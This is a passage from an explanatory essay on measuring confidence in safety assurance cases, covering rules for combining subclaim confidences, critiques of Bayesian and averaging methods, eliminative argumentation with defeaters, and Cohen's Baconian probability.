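Whether subclaims are independent matters a great deal, especially when they are weak. Two subclaims each held with 49% confidence give a combined confidence of 74% if they are independent, 49% if they eliminate exactly the same concerns, and 98% if they eliminate entirely different ones. Applying the independence rule to the 94.3% and 86.4% from the hypothetical test and proof would give 99.2%, but the correct figure is 86.4%.

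When one subclaim eliminates every concern that the others do, the others add nothing, so the combined confidence is the highest individual confidence, here 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby call this containment and see little use for it except as a cautious limit when the subclaims may not be independent. But even this limit, 94.3%, would be too high for the hypothetical test and proof, because the proof casts doubt on the test.

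Another rule is for subclaims that cover separate parts of the problem, such as different hazards or operating conditions. The assessor gives each part a weight according to how much of the total concern it contains, and takes the weighted average. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both at once. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the corresponding subclaims, the average is

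0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905.

This average is a correct probability if exactly one of the parts will apply, as when a vehicle will make a single journey in dry, wet or icy conditions. But if the claim is that the engineers have dealt with every hazard, all three subclaims must be true, and the probability of that cannot exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest one. In that case, the 90.5% measures how much of the risk the argument covers, and a regulator who read it as the chance that every hazard is under control would be too optimistic.

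Finally, subclaims may build on one another in sequence. In an AI example that Bloomfield and Rushby take from Barrett and colleagues, a developer has to detect a new kind of cyber attack, then revise the safety case, then take the system offline. Each step matters only if the earlier ones succeed, so the overall confidence is the confidence in the first step, times the confidence in the second given the first, times the confidence in the third given both. With conditional confidences of 0.89 and 0.95 for the later steps, the three-subclaim example gives 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.761.

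In the following table, c is the confidence in a subclaim, d is the doubt about it (1 − c), and w is its weight.

| Rule | Formula | How the subclaims are related | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) | All needed, any dependence | 0.55 |
| Product | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | All needed, independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | c₁ × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) | All needed, each builds on the last | 0.761 |
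| Average | (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) ÷ 3 | Separate parts of equal weight | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | Separate parts with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Containment | highest of c₁, c₂, c₃ | One covers all that the others cover | 0.9 |
| Diverse support | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | Overlapping, with independent doubts | 0.997 |

The results differ so much partly because the same number means different things in different rows. In the product rule, 0.9 is the probability that a subclaim is true. In the rule for diverse support, it is the share of concerns about the parent claim that the subclaim eliminates. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this departs from ordinary logic. Their logical check requires the subclaims about testing and static analysis both to be true, while their calculation counts every concern that either one eliminates. This is reasonable because a program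 can be free of unreachable code even if one of the two methods was faulty. But an assessor has to decide which relationship holds at every branch of the argument, and a mistake can change the result more than any plausible error in the confidences.

### Conditions and dependencies

Most steps in an argument also have conditions. Testing and static analysis reinforce each other only if they are different enough, and dividing a claim by hazard works only if the list of hazards is complete. Assurance 2.0 records such a condition as a "sideclaim", and assessors multiply the combined confidence by their confidence in the sideclaim. If they are only 90% confident that testing and static analysis are adequately diverse and independent, the 99.5% falls to 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone.

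Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network for more complicated dependencies. Their example is a claim that software is correct, which rests on passed tests, a correct specification and a correct oracle. Averaging the confidence in these three (97%, 99% and 92%) gives 96%. The network, with probabilities they say they "plucked from the air", gives 99.5% after a successful test.

The test contributes little to that higher figure, because under the assumed probabilities the software already had a 98.5% chance of being correct before anyone tested it. The network also shows that incorrect software would pass the test 33% of the time, largely because the oracle is poor. Requiring a specification suited to testing reduces that rate to 13%. An assessor who saw only the final 99.5% would have no reason to examine the oracle.

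The argument does not record these dependencies, so someone has to work them out. In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a network that largely follows the structure of the argument and takes weighted averages at each step. Bloomfield and Rushby object that such a network is as complex as Bayesian methods but lacks their main advantage, the ability to represent dependencies among subclaims.

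### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods to see whether any such calculation can be trusted. Five used Bayesian networks. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, which separate evidence for a claim, evidence against it and the remaining uncertainty. The last used weighted averages.

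Researchers had mostly defended their methods with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway kept the structure and settings of these examples where they could, changed some of the inputs, and looked for implausible answers, which they found for nine of the 12 methods. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an unsuitable one.

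Ayoub and colleagues propose a method that averages the support for separate hazards. In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards, and engineers have used formal proofs to show that they eliminated 20 of them. The method gives the safety claim a score of 0.801. If someone entered the wrong premises into the proof tool for one hazard, that proof is worthless and its score falls from 0.8 to 0.05. But the overall score falls only to 0.765, and the method still accepts the argument. It also accepts the argument, with a score of 0.777, when operating records show that another hazard occurs far more often than the safety limit allows.

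The score also depends on how engineers divide up the hazards. If they describe 19 of the well-supported hazards as one and change nothing else, the flawed proof counts for a third of the average instead of a twenty-first. Graydon and Holloway report that the score drops to 0.079, but they seem to have divided the sum of three values by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555, which is still a large change to result from wording alone.

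Another counterexample concerns a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues, in which the safety of a system depends partly on whether engineers have identified all its hazards. The original example assumed 85% confidence that the hazard analysis was complete and gave 89.460% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway raised the 85% to 99.9%, the result was 89.996%. When they lowered it to 0.1%, which means almost no trust in the hazard analysis, the result was still 86.404%. The cause is a table of probabilities in the network, which makes the premises at least 80% likely to be adequate even if the hazard list is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues had called the table "very arbitrary".

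Methods that multiply confidence have the opposite problem. Graydon and Holloway tested Cyra and Górski's method on a system with 20 hazards. The assessor was certain that engineers had dealt with four of the hazards, had very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about three. The method gave very low confidence that the system was safe. It gave the same rating when the assessor was certain about 19 hazards and had almost no support for the claim about the remaining one. A regulator could not use this rating to distinguish ordinary uncertainty from a serious gap.

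Graydon and Holloway found only two attempts to test any of the methods on people. In one, 31 master's students judged simple arguments. The method's results differed from their judgments by roughly one step on a verbal scale, about as much as the students' own judgments varied when repeated, but the researchers had used the same data to set up the method. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate, which shows only what they expected. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these methods to approve critical systems without strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. They do not claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong.

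### How much depends on checking soundness first

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples do not apply to their method, because they calculate probabilities only for arguments that assessors have already judged logically sound. An assessor who found a worthless proof or contrary operating records would stop and have the case corrected before calculating anything. They maintain this position in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2026), a revised version of the report.

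The calculation properly accounts for doubt about the hazard analysis without needing the soundness check. Completeness of the hazard list is a sideclaim, so the calculation multiplies confidence in the other subclaims by confidence in it. If confidence in the other subclaims is 90%, the result is 76.5% with 85% confidence in the sideclaim, 89.9% with 99.9%, and 0.09% with 0.1%.

Bloomfield and Rushby also answer the objection about dividing up hazards. Suppose two subclaims have confidence of 95% and 50%, so their simple average is 72.5%. If an engineer splits the stronger one into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because splitting a test campaign into ten parts would leave less evidence for each. That answer may not work for hazards, where a single proof could support all ten parts equally well. Weighting the subclaims is a better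 defence. If the original subclaim had half the total weight and its ten parts share that half, the average stays at 72.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their own new rules, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many strong ones. With equal weights, 19 subclaims at 95% and one at 5% average 90.5%. Their reply in this case depends entirely on the earlier soundness check, because nothing else prevents an assessor from accepting such an argument.

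The check gives only a yes or no, so an argument can pass with a weak subclaim. Suppose an assessor judges all 20 subclaims to be true, but is 95% sure of 19 and only 70% sure of the other. The argument passes, and the average is about 94%, barely below the 95% it would be if all were equally strong. Yet if the claim above needs all 20, confidence in it cannot exceed 70%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that calculating probabilities helps to reveal such subclaims, but in this example the assessor would notice the problem from the 70% itself, not from the average. They also suggest using the product of the confidences and the sum of the doubts as additional warnings. This would help, because the weak subclaim reduces the product from 36% to 26%.

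Other researchers try to represent doubt explicitly in the calculation. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes giving every element of an argument separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and carrying all three up to the top-level claim. This can distinguish a claim with strong evidence against it from one with hardly any evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby object that earlier methods of this type are meant to assess logic, contrary evidence and strength of support all at once. Several of the methods for which Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples are also of this type.

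If an argument's probability means something only after people have judged the argument sound, then the decision to accept it rests mostly on that judgment. The probability can still help an assessor compare two versions of an argument or see where better evidence would make the most difference. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) said its main uses were for less critical systems, where developers trade confidence against cost, and for assessing residual doubts. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby also warned against giving much weight to the absolute values for higher-level claims. That makes it hard to use the final figure as the probability in a plant's risk calculation, which was the original reason for wanting a number.

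Experiments could show whether to trust the figures more. Graydon and Holloway suggest giving the same argument to several assessors to see if they reach similar figures, and comparing the figures for different acceptable arguments about the same system. They also suggest checking whether systems with higher figures later have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report answers the counterexamples by reasoning and calculation, and includes no such experiment.

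## Confidence as the removal of reasons for doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a probability only after people have searched the argument for faults. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein made that search the whole method, which they later called eliminative argumentation. For them, confidence depends on which of the known doubts the assessor has removed, and has "little or nothing to do with" the probability that a claim is true.

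### Three kinds of defeater

The method starts from defeasible reasoning, the philosophers' term for reasoning that supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. A standard example, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein also use in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), is "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird". This is reasonable until someone learns that Tweety is a penguin. Arguments of this kind have the form

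if E, then usually C, unless R, S, T, …

where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. The dots are part of the formula because nobody ever knows the complete list of exceptions.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which attack the conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which attack the step from the evidence to the conclusion. Henry Prakken drew attention to undermining defeaters, which attack the evidence itself. All three can apply to one test report, such as the report of 4,603 demands without a failure, used to support the claim that the system fails fewer than once in 1,000 demands.

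A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, another plant with the same system may have recorded three failures in 200 real demands. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the report, such as the possibility that the testers ran an earlier version of the software. The current version may still be reliable, but this test would not show it. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the report, even if the report is accurate. For example, the testers may have restarted the system before every demand, whereas in the plant it runs for months and accumulates old data. All 4,603 successes would then be genuine but might be little evidence of how the system behaves in use.

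The same doubt can be classified differently depending on how the evidence is worded. If the evidence is "4,603 random demands without a failure", a doubt about randomness undermines the evidence. If it is "4,603 demands without a failure", the same doubt undercuts the inference. The labels matter less than getting the assessor to question every claim, every piece of evidence and every inference. Goodenough and colleagues also attach no special importance to defeaters that would prove the claim false, because they aim to remove every reason for doubt.

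### How the method works

Supporting a claim by elimination goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 criticised people for generalising from lists of favourable cases. An example from the 2012 report illustrates his objection. A program has four blocks of code, and the claim is that no block contains an error so gross that it appears every time the block runs. One test runs three of the blocks without a failure. This removes three doubts and leaves the fourth block unexamined. Running the same test a thousand more times would remove no further doubt, so it would add no confidence. Goodenough and colleagues call a successful test "by itself, meaningless" until someone has worked out which doubt it eliminates.

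Their 2013 paper applies the whole procedure to the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. The case's author first asks what would cast doubt on this. Experts reviewing the design might find an ambiguity, or users might press the wrong keys because of one. The author then looks for evidence that removes each doubt. An ordinary safety case would stop once it had this evidence, which here is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that contain no such errors.

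In eliminative argumentation, the author next looks for reasons to doubt the evidence. The experts may have reviewed an old design, and the logs may be inaccurate. The author also looks for reasons to doubt the inferences. The review may have been careless, and the trials may have involved too few users, unusual users or unusual conditions. The author answers four of these six doubts. The other two, that the users or the conditions were unusual, remain as residual doubts, and the reader can decide whether they deserve more work.

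A diagram of such an argument is called a confidence map. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) explains how the 2015 version of the method ends the map's branches. "OK" on an inference means that it is true by definition, so it leaves no room for doubt. "Assumed OK" means that the argument's author thinks raising another doubt would be unproductive. A reviewer can challenge either mark.

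### The test of 4,603 demands as a confidence map

Graydon reproduces a 2015 map for the same test and claim. The map supports the claim with the test and with a second claim, that the program contains no errors. The evidence for the second claim is that static analysis found no coding errors. The map marks the inference from "no errors" to "reliable" as "OK".

The table below adds doubts from the 2012 report and from slides by Goodenough (2015), *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, along with a doubt about whether the demands are independent. The answers are hypothetical.

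| Line of support | Doubt | Kind | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The testers did not choose demands in the proportions of real operation | Undermining | They used plant records, which include few cases of several faults at once | Open |
| Testing | The oracle accepted wrong outputs | Undermining | It compared every output with the specification | Assumed OK |
| Testing | The testers ran a different version of the software | Undermining | Configuration records match the installed version | Assumed OK |
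| Testing | One demand affects the next | Undercutting | The system resets after each shutdown | Assumed OK |
| Static analysis | The tool misses some coding errors | Undermining | A second tool found nothing more | Assumed OK |
| Static analysis | A reviewer dismissed a genuine warning | Undermining | Another engineer checked every dismissal | Assumed OK |
| Static analysis | The engineers did not analyse all the code | Undermining | None yet | Open |
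| Static analysis | The program has other errors, such as in timing or specification | Rebutting | None yet | Open |

An assessor might summarise all this as "95% sure". A regulator who saw only that figure would not know what to ask for next. With the table, the regulator could ask for tests with several faults at once, or for an analysis of the remaining code. Another assessor might give the same figure because of a different doubt, which would need a different remedy.

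A reader can also use the table to find a mistake in it. The author has assumed that the oracle is sound because it compared outputs with the specification, but the last row leaves open whether the specification is right. If it is wrong, the oracle may have accepted wrong outputs, so the second row should be open too. The static analysis would not help, because it looks for coding errors and does not check whether the specification describes the plant correctly. Littlewood and Wright used their network to show that this kind of shared weakness can make two favourable results less convincing than one. A confidence map can help a reviewer notice such a weakness, although it does not calculate the effect on confidence.

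The map also helps when contrary evidence appears. Suppose the system fails on the 2,317th demand. Goodenough's slides list several possible responses. The engineers can fix the system, limit the conditions in which the plant relies on it, show that the reported failure was not a failure, or accept the evidence and the lower confidence that follows. If they fix the software, the doubt about the version returns, because the earlier successes came from a program that the plant will no longer use.

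The map does not show how large each doubt is. The 2015 version divides the test into a batch of 4,100 demands and another of 503. If the system has passed only the first batch, one of the two doubts remains and the job looks half done. The probability is more informative here. A system that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands has about a 1.7% chance of passing 4,100 tests and a 1% chance of passing 4,603, so most of the work is complete.

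The two approaches can work together when someone has the data to measure a doubt. Goodenough and Weinstock (2015), in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, consider a physical triangle with sides of 3 and 4 that meet at a right angle, and the claim, with 99% confidence, that the third side is within 0.02 of 5. Pythagoras' theorem gives exactly 5, but only for an ideal triangle. If there is 99% confidence that each length is within 0.02 of its stated value, and 99% confidence that the angle is within 1 degree of a right angle, their calculation gives only 66% confidence in the claim. A proof about software raises similar doubts, because the proof may contain a bug, the model may not match the real system, or the theorem may not express the property that the engineers care about. Nobody has a way to calculate the effect of most of the doubts in the table above, and Goodenough and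 Weinstock remark that they were fortunate to have one for the triangle.

### Reports from practice

Much of the case for the method is psychological. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) cites the Nimrod review, which found that everyone involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. Asking people to argue that a system is unsafe is meant to use the same bias to help them notice evidence of danger.

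The software company BlackBerry QNX tried this on its operating system. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, reports that the company had prepared six assurance cases for the product between 2010 and 2016, each both in a standard notation and as a Bayesian network. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company used eliminative argumentation and dropped the network. It found more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some were trivial, but others took time to fix and led to 13 requests to the certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In each request, the company admitted a departure from the standard and set out a plan to correct it.

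The company required programmers to publish static analysis results whenever they submitted a code change for review. In previous years, it had asked whether programmers followed this rule. They said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. This time it asked whether they could think of any occasion when someone had not followed it. Some replied that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, the programmer did not always publish new results with the next version. This had worried them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report. The company also found that its fault injection tests, which deliberately introduce errors, did not represent the random errors that occur in real use.

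This is one company's account of one product. No second team assessed the same release by the old method, and a seventh look might have found some of the problems anyway. Hobbs says that ordinary audits could have found all the examples in the paper, although they had not. The story about the programmers suggests, plausibly, that changing the question may have helped. But a company could change its questions without drawing a confidence map, so the experience supports looking for doubts more strongly than using the notation.

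Diemert and colleagues applied the method to part of the safety case for an air traffic control system to show how a case can account for evidence that does not exist yet. They explain the idea with a simple sorting routine. The doubt is that the routine has a defect. Inspection and unit tests give moderate confidence that it has none, and the map includes a rule that a formal proof, not yet available, would raise this to high. The method leaves such grades to engineering judgment. The air traffic control example shows that engineers can express part of a real safety case in this form, but not that doing so improves their decisions.

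For *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) interviewed practitioners about how they assess confidence and what makes it difficult. The resulting requirements for a new method include support for counterarguments, results that people can interpret, less subjectivity and criteria for when to stop. Diemert then developed Certus, a method in which assessors express belief in phrases such as "very high" and a program works out what these imply for the whole argument. The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners want, but they cannot establish that people who list defeaters approve fewer dangerous systems, which would take a comparison of decisions or accident records.

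### Generating and recording defeaters

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes two evaluations of whether language models can suggest useful defeaters. In the first, three reviewers examined 171 generated defeaters. About 52% gave concrete information about what the problem was, where it applied and why it mattered, while about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In the second, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions to them. The practitioners also found defeaters that the model had missed (about 23%), and the model suggested some that they had missed (about 30%).

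Viger argues that this is a relatively safe use of a language model, because an invented doubt makes engineers too cautious, while an invented reassurance could make them overconfident. That is true of a single suggestion, but a long list of plausible doubts could still persuade engineers that they had covered everything, and checking poor suggestions takes time they could spend looking for better ones. The 32% measures what practitioners considered worth including, not whether the doubts were justified or the systems became safer. Language models have improved since this work, so current ones may do better.

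Good records matter more as lists of defeaters grow longer. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that defeaters are documented inconsistently, often without the reasons for raising or dismissing them. It notes that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". The paper proposes a standard card that records the doubt, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how engineers have responded.

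One of their examples is a drone that has to detect and avoid other aircraft. The safety case relied on the assumption that combining several sensors would make detection more reliable. The card describes how the sensors can disagree in glare or partial cloud, making the drone alternate between "avoid" and "ignore", and it records delayed manoeuvres in two of eight test flights. The proposed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but the card lists two limitations: some drones cannot use this remedy, and a risk of missing other aircraft remains. This detail would be far more useful to a later engineer than "unless detection fails". Gohar and colleagues have demonstrated the cards on two systems but have not yet studied how other people use them, and they warn that authors could still choose defeaters that make a case look good.

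### Where the doubting stops

The method could in principle continue forever, because each answer to a doubt can raise another doubt. Configuration records may show that the testers used the right version, but the records could be wrong, and so could any check on them. Goodenough and colleagues accept this, but in practice they stop when a statement seems so obvious that no further doubt is credible and more argument would not increase confidence. They add that a safety case is always open to revision, and that their method makes the decision to stop visible.

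This is a good answer to the objection of infinite regress, which applies to every method of justification. An assessor who calculates a probability also stops somewhere, by accepting a prior or assuming that the tests are independent. But the answer provides no rule for where to stop, so two competent authors could stop in different places. The organisation that writes a safety case usually wants a regulator to accept it, and an author who stops early may have fewer open doubts to report than one who keeps looking. The "assumed OK" marks protect against stopping too early only if a reviewer with enough knowledge and independence examines them.

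Diemert and colleagues write that real systems almost always have some residual doubt that nobody can resolve, so it would be impractical to require that none remain. Someone therefore has to decide how much doubt is tolerable.

### Doubts that nobody thought of

A more serious objection is that the list may omit the doubt that matters most. *Eliminative Induction* itself contains an example. Its argument that the keypad design is safe depends on the inference that if the engineers have dealt with every design error they identified, they have dealt with every design error, which is false if they missed one.

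Philosophers have long raised the same objection to arguments by elimination in science, which list the possible explanations and rule out all but one. If the list is incomplete, the conclusion may be wrong. *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026) describes the recurring observation that influential arguments of this kind failed because of alternatives their proponents could not have foreseen.

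Goodenough and colleagues concede in their 2012 report that nobody will identify all the defeaters, just as no hazard analysis is likely to find every hazard, so they propose finding as many as is reasonable and practicable. Their method also treats incompleteness as a defeater, so the keypad map includes the possibility that the engineers missed a relevant design error. Diemert and colleagues suggest answering this kind of doubt with evidence about how the search was done. If experienced people used a systematic method to work through the ways each component could fail, there is some reason to think they found the important ones, and any remaining doubt stays in the case.

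The reply is honest, but the experience at QNX shows that a competent search can miss many problems. Six professionally prepared cases had passed their audits with more than 20 problems undiscovered, and Hobbs's account doesn't show that work on the seventh uncovered all the rest. "All identified doubts eliminated" could therefore mean that the system is excellent or that the search was superficial.

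In principle, a probability accounts for unknown doubts better than a confidence map does. The doubt x in Bloomfield and colleagues' bound, x + y − xy, covers every way the claim could be false, including ways nobody has imagined. A confidence map can only mention unknown doubts in a box that looks like all the others. But an assessor choosing x cannot list the unknown doubts either, and would need evidence about how good the search for doubts was.

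One way to get such evidence is to have two teams list doubts separately and compare the lists, much as ecologists estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recatching animals. Suppose each team finds 20 doubts and 16 are the same. The second team has found 80% of the first team's doubts, which suggests that its 20 doubts are about 80% of all doubts, so the total is about 25. Together the teams have found 24 and have probably missed one. If only five doubts were the same, the estimated total would be 80, and the teams would have missed about 45. The estimate will be too low if the teams have similar training and overlook the same things. It also cannot account for a doubt that nobody could have thought of at the time.

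## Counting doubts and ranking support: what Baconian probability means

A confidence map can run to many pages, so a manager or regulator may want a short summary. Eliminative argumentation provides one in the form i|n, where n is the number of defeaters identified and i is the number eliminated. A case with six of its eight identified defeaters eliminated has a count of 6|8. Goodenough and colleagues call this figure a Baconian probability and credit it to the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. However, Cohen used i|n for a rank, and the count lacks the conditions that make his ranks comparable.

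### Testing a claim in varied circumstances

In *The New Organon*, Bacon called generalising from a list of favourable cases "a childish affair" and proposed compiling three tables instead. For heat, the first table lists hot things, such as sunlight, lightning and fresh horse dung. The second lists things that resemble these but are not hot, and the third lists things whose heat varies, such as animals, which grow hotter with exercise. The investigator then uses the tables to reject explanations. For instance, heat cannot consist in thinness of substance, because dense iron can become red-hot.

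Bacon thought that support for a generalisation grows with the number of relevant circumstances in which it holds. Graydon notes that Bacon planned to define this kind of induction more precisely in a later volume but never did.

Cohen developed a system of grades in the 1970s and illustrated it with the zoologist Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether bees returned to it. The bees might have been following a smell or a shape, so he varied these as well.

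Cohen's method starts from a list of relevant variables for each field of enquiry. A variable is relevant if changing it is enough to falsify at least one generalisation in that field. The investigator orders the variables, starting with the one most likely to expose a false generalisation, and designs a series of tests t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. Each test repeats every earlier manipulation and adds a new one. If a claim passes every test up to tᵢ and no further, its grade is i|n.

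Levi (2008), in *Laurence Jonathan Cohen*, explains that the first test involves only observation in normal circumstances, without manipulation. If the relevant variables for claims about bees and colour are odour, shape and brightness, in that order, the tests would be as follows.

| Test | What the investigator varies | What a failure might show |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | Nothing | Bees do not return to the blue card |
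| t₂ | Odour | Bees follow the smell |
| t₃ | Odour and shape, in every combination | Bees follow the shape |
| t₄ | Odour, shape and brightness, in every combination | Bees see only how light or dark the card is |

If the claim passes t₃ but fails t₄, its grade is 3|4. It keeps that grade despite the failure, because it still holds in the circumstances that the first three tests covered.

Grades can be compared because the tests are ordered and each includes the earlier ones. A claim graded 3|4 has survived everything that a claim graded 2|4 has survived, and something more. But the grades do not show how much more support it has. The step from 2|4 to 3|4 may matter far more than the step from 3|4 to 4|4, just as the gap between first and second place in a race may be larger than that between second and third.

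Repeating a test cannot raise the grade. If a thousand more bees return to the same blue card, with the same smell and shape, the claim stays at 1|4, because nobody has tested it in a new kind of circumstance. But repetition can lower the grade by showing that an earlier pass was a mistake.

Cohen applied the same reasoning to statistical claims. A larger sample can justify more statistical confidence in an estimate, but a higher grade requires samples taken under different conditions. Suppose all 4,603 demands on the reactor protection system were simulated with the plant at full power. Ten times as many would support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000 at full power, but they would not show how the system behaves during startup.

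The grade does not replace the statistics, though. If testers ran only ten demands in each of four operating conditions, a system that fails on 1 in 100 demands would pass all 40 about two times in three. An assessor needs to know both the number of demands and their variety, and Cohen kept the two measures separate.

### How grades combine

Cohen's grades follow different rules from ordinary probabilities. A claim that two things are both true, called a conjunction, takes the lower of their two grades. If "bees can tell blue from grey" has a grade of 3|4 and "bees can tell yellow from grey" has a grade of 2|4, the claim that they can do both has a grade of 2|4, because both claims have passed t₂ but only one has passed t₃. If the two claims were instead independent and had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the conjunction would have a probability of 0.72, which is lower than either.

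Grades for a claim and its negation do not add up to one. Before any test, "bees can tell colours apart" and "bees cannot tell colours apart" both have a grade of zero. If the first claim later reaches 3|4, the second stays at zero, whereas a probability of 3/4 for one would mean 1/4 for the other. In *On the Necessity of Evaluating Safety Evidence Weight*, Grigorova and Maibaum describe zero on this scale as a lack of proof, which further evidence can change. An assessor who knows nothing about a new system can therefore give zero to both "it is safe" and "it is unsafe" without choosing a prior.

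Levi applies these rules to a puzzle about lotteries. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who accepts every claim that is at least 99% probable will accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is false. On Cohen's account, there is no proof that any particular ticket will lose or that it will win, so both claims have a grade of zero and it is sensible to suspend judgment.

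The lottery also shows that the grades don't capture how small risks accumulate. Suppose a plant has 1,000 components, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year. There is a 63% chance that at least one will fail. If the claims that the individual components will work all have a grade of 3|4, the claim that all of them will work also has a grade of 3|4, just as it would with only two components. Taking the lowest grade does avoid making a long argument look hopeless, which multiplying probabilities can do, as when 100 subclaims held with 99% confidence gave 37%.

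### Chains of inference

Cohen concentrated on single inferences, but a test report usually supports a claim through several. David Schum, who studied how people use evidence in law and elsewhere, extended the method to chains of inference. His main example was a witness's testimony, but the method also works for a test report. Suppose the report states that the software responded correctly to a simulated demand. An assessor might infer that the test equipment recorded a shutdown signal, then that the software sent one, and then that shutting down was the right response.

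Each step relies on a generalisation, such as "reports match what the equipment recorded", and has its own list of questions about whether the generalisation holds in this case. If the answers to i₁ of the n₁ questions about the first step are favourable, the assessor accepts its conclusion at grade i₁|n₁ and uses it as the premise of the second step. Schum pointed out that unanswered questions accumulate along the chain. After three steps, there are

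(n₁ − i₁) + (n₂ − i₂) + (n₃ − i₃)

of them. If the assessor has settled 4 of 5 questions about the first step, 2 of 3 about the second and 3 of 6 about the third, five remain open. This matches the common view that a longer chain of reasoning deserves less confidence.

Schum repeatedly wrote that grades cannot be combined algebraically, yet the formula looks like arithmetic on grades, and in an earlier version he even added the numerators and denominators to make a single fraction. Graydon suggests reconciling the two by treating the totals only as an illustration of why a higher grade means better support, and comparing chains step by step. A chain with grades of 4, 2 and 3 is then at least as well supported as one with grades of 3, 2 and 3, provided that the same questions apply in the same order. If the second chain instead has grades of 2, 3 and 3, neither chain ranks above the other,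 because each is stronger at a different step.

### From a grade to a count

Goodenough defines confidence as "absence of doubt", so it seems natural to count the doubts. In eliminative argumentation, n is the number of defeaters at the ends of the branches of a confidence map, and i is the number eliminated. Graydon identifies three of Cohen's conditions that eliminative argumentation drops: the tests no longer belong to a particular class of hypotheses, they have no order, and they do not include one another.

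Cohen had considered measuring support by the number of relevant trials a hypothesis had passed, but rejected the idea, partly because a single variable can be especially good at exposing false hypotheses. He suggested that, for a claim about birds' plumage, whether the birds are mating is perhaps more relevant than the temperature.

The 2012 report by Goodenough and colleagues applies the count to the claim that none of the four blocks in its example program contains a gross error. The single test of three blocks eliminates three of the four defeaters that attack this claim directly. The inference is true by definition, which eliminates its only defeater. Three defeaters for the evidence remain: the testers may have misjudged the result, tested an old version, or been wrong about which blocks ran. The counts are therefore 3|4, 1|1 and 0|3, and the report adds them to get 4|8.

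The notation 4|8 records eight doubts, of which four remain, so it is not a probability of one half and should not be simplified to 1|2. Even so, readers may take it to mean that the work is half done, although nobody has checked any part of the evidence. Cohen's rule of taking the lowest grade would give zero here. He held that zero means the same thing for every class of hypotheses, so his system allows this comparison.

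The same example shows how the count differs from a probability. The authors assume that each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such an error. The probability that the program has none therefore rises from about 99.6% before the test to 99.9% afterwards, while the count for the blocks rises from 0|4 to 3|4. The authors find the count more informative about why the test should increase confidence. The count does show more clearly what the test examined, but someone deciding whether to run the program would also want to know that such errors were unlikely from the start.

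In another case, the count discards information that matters. The report considers a defeater that 15,000 successful tests are enough to eliminate, and says 30,000 would add no further confidence. But under the uniform prior, doubling the tests would halve the chance of failure on the next demand. To get credit for the extra tests, someone building a confidence map would have to replace the claim with a stricter one.

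### Why a higher count can mean weaker support

Graydon first objects that doubts differ in importance. Suppose the claim is that some software meets a safety requirement, and the evidence is a test report. One defeater is that the testers used the wrong version. Another is that random bit flips in memory corrupted the report while someone was writing it. The second is possible, but so unlikely that many readers would find it absurd. Eliminating either one gives a count of 1|2, although an assessor should be far more worried if the doubt about the version remains.

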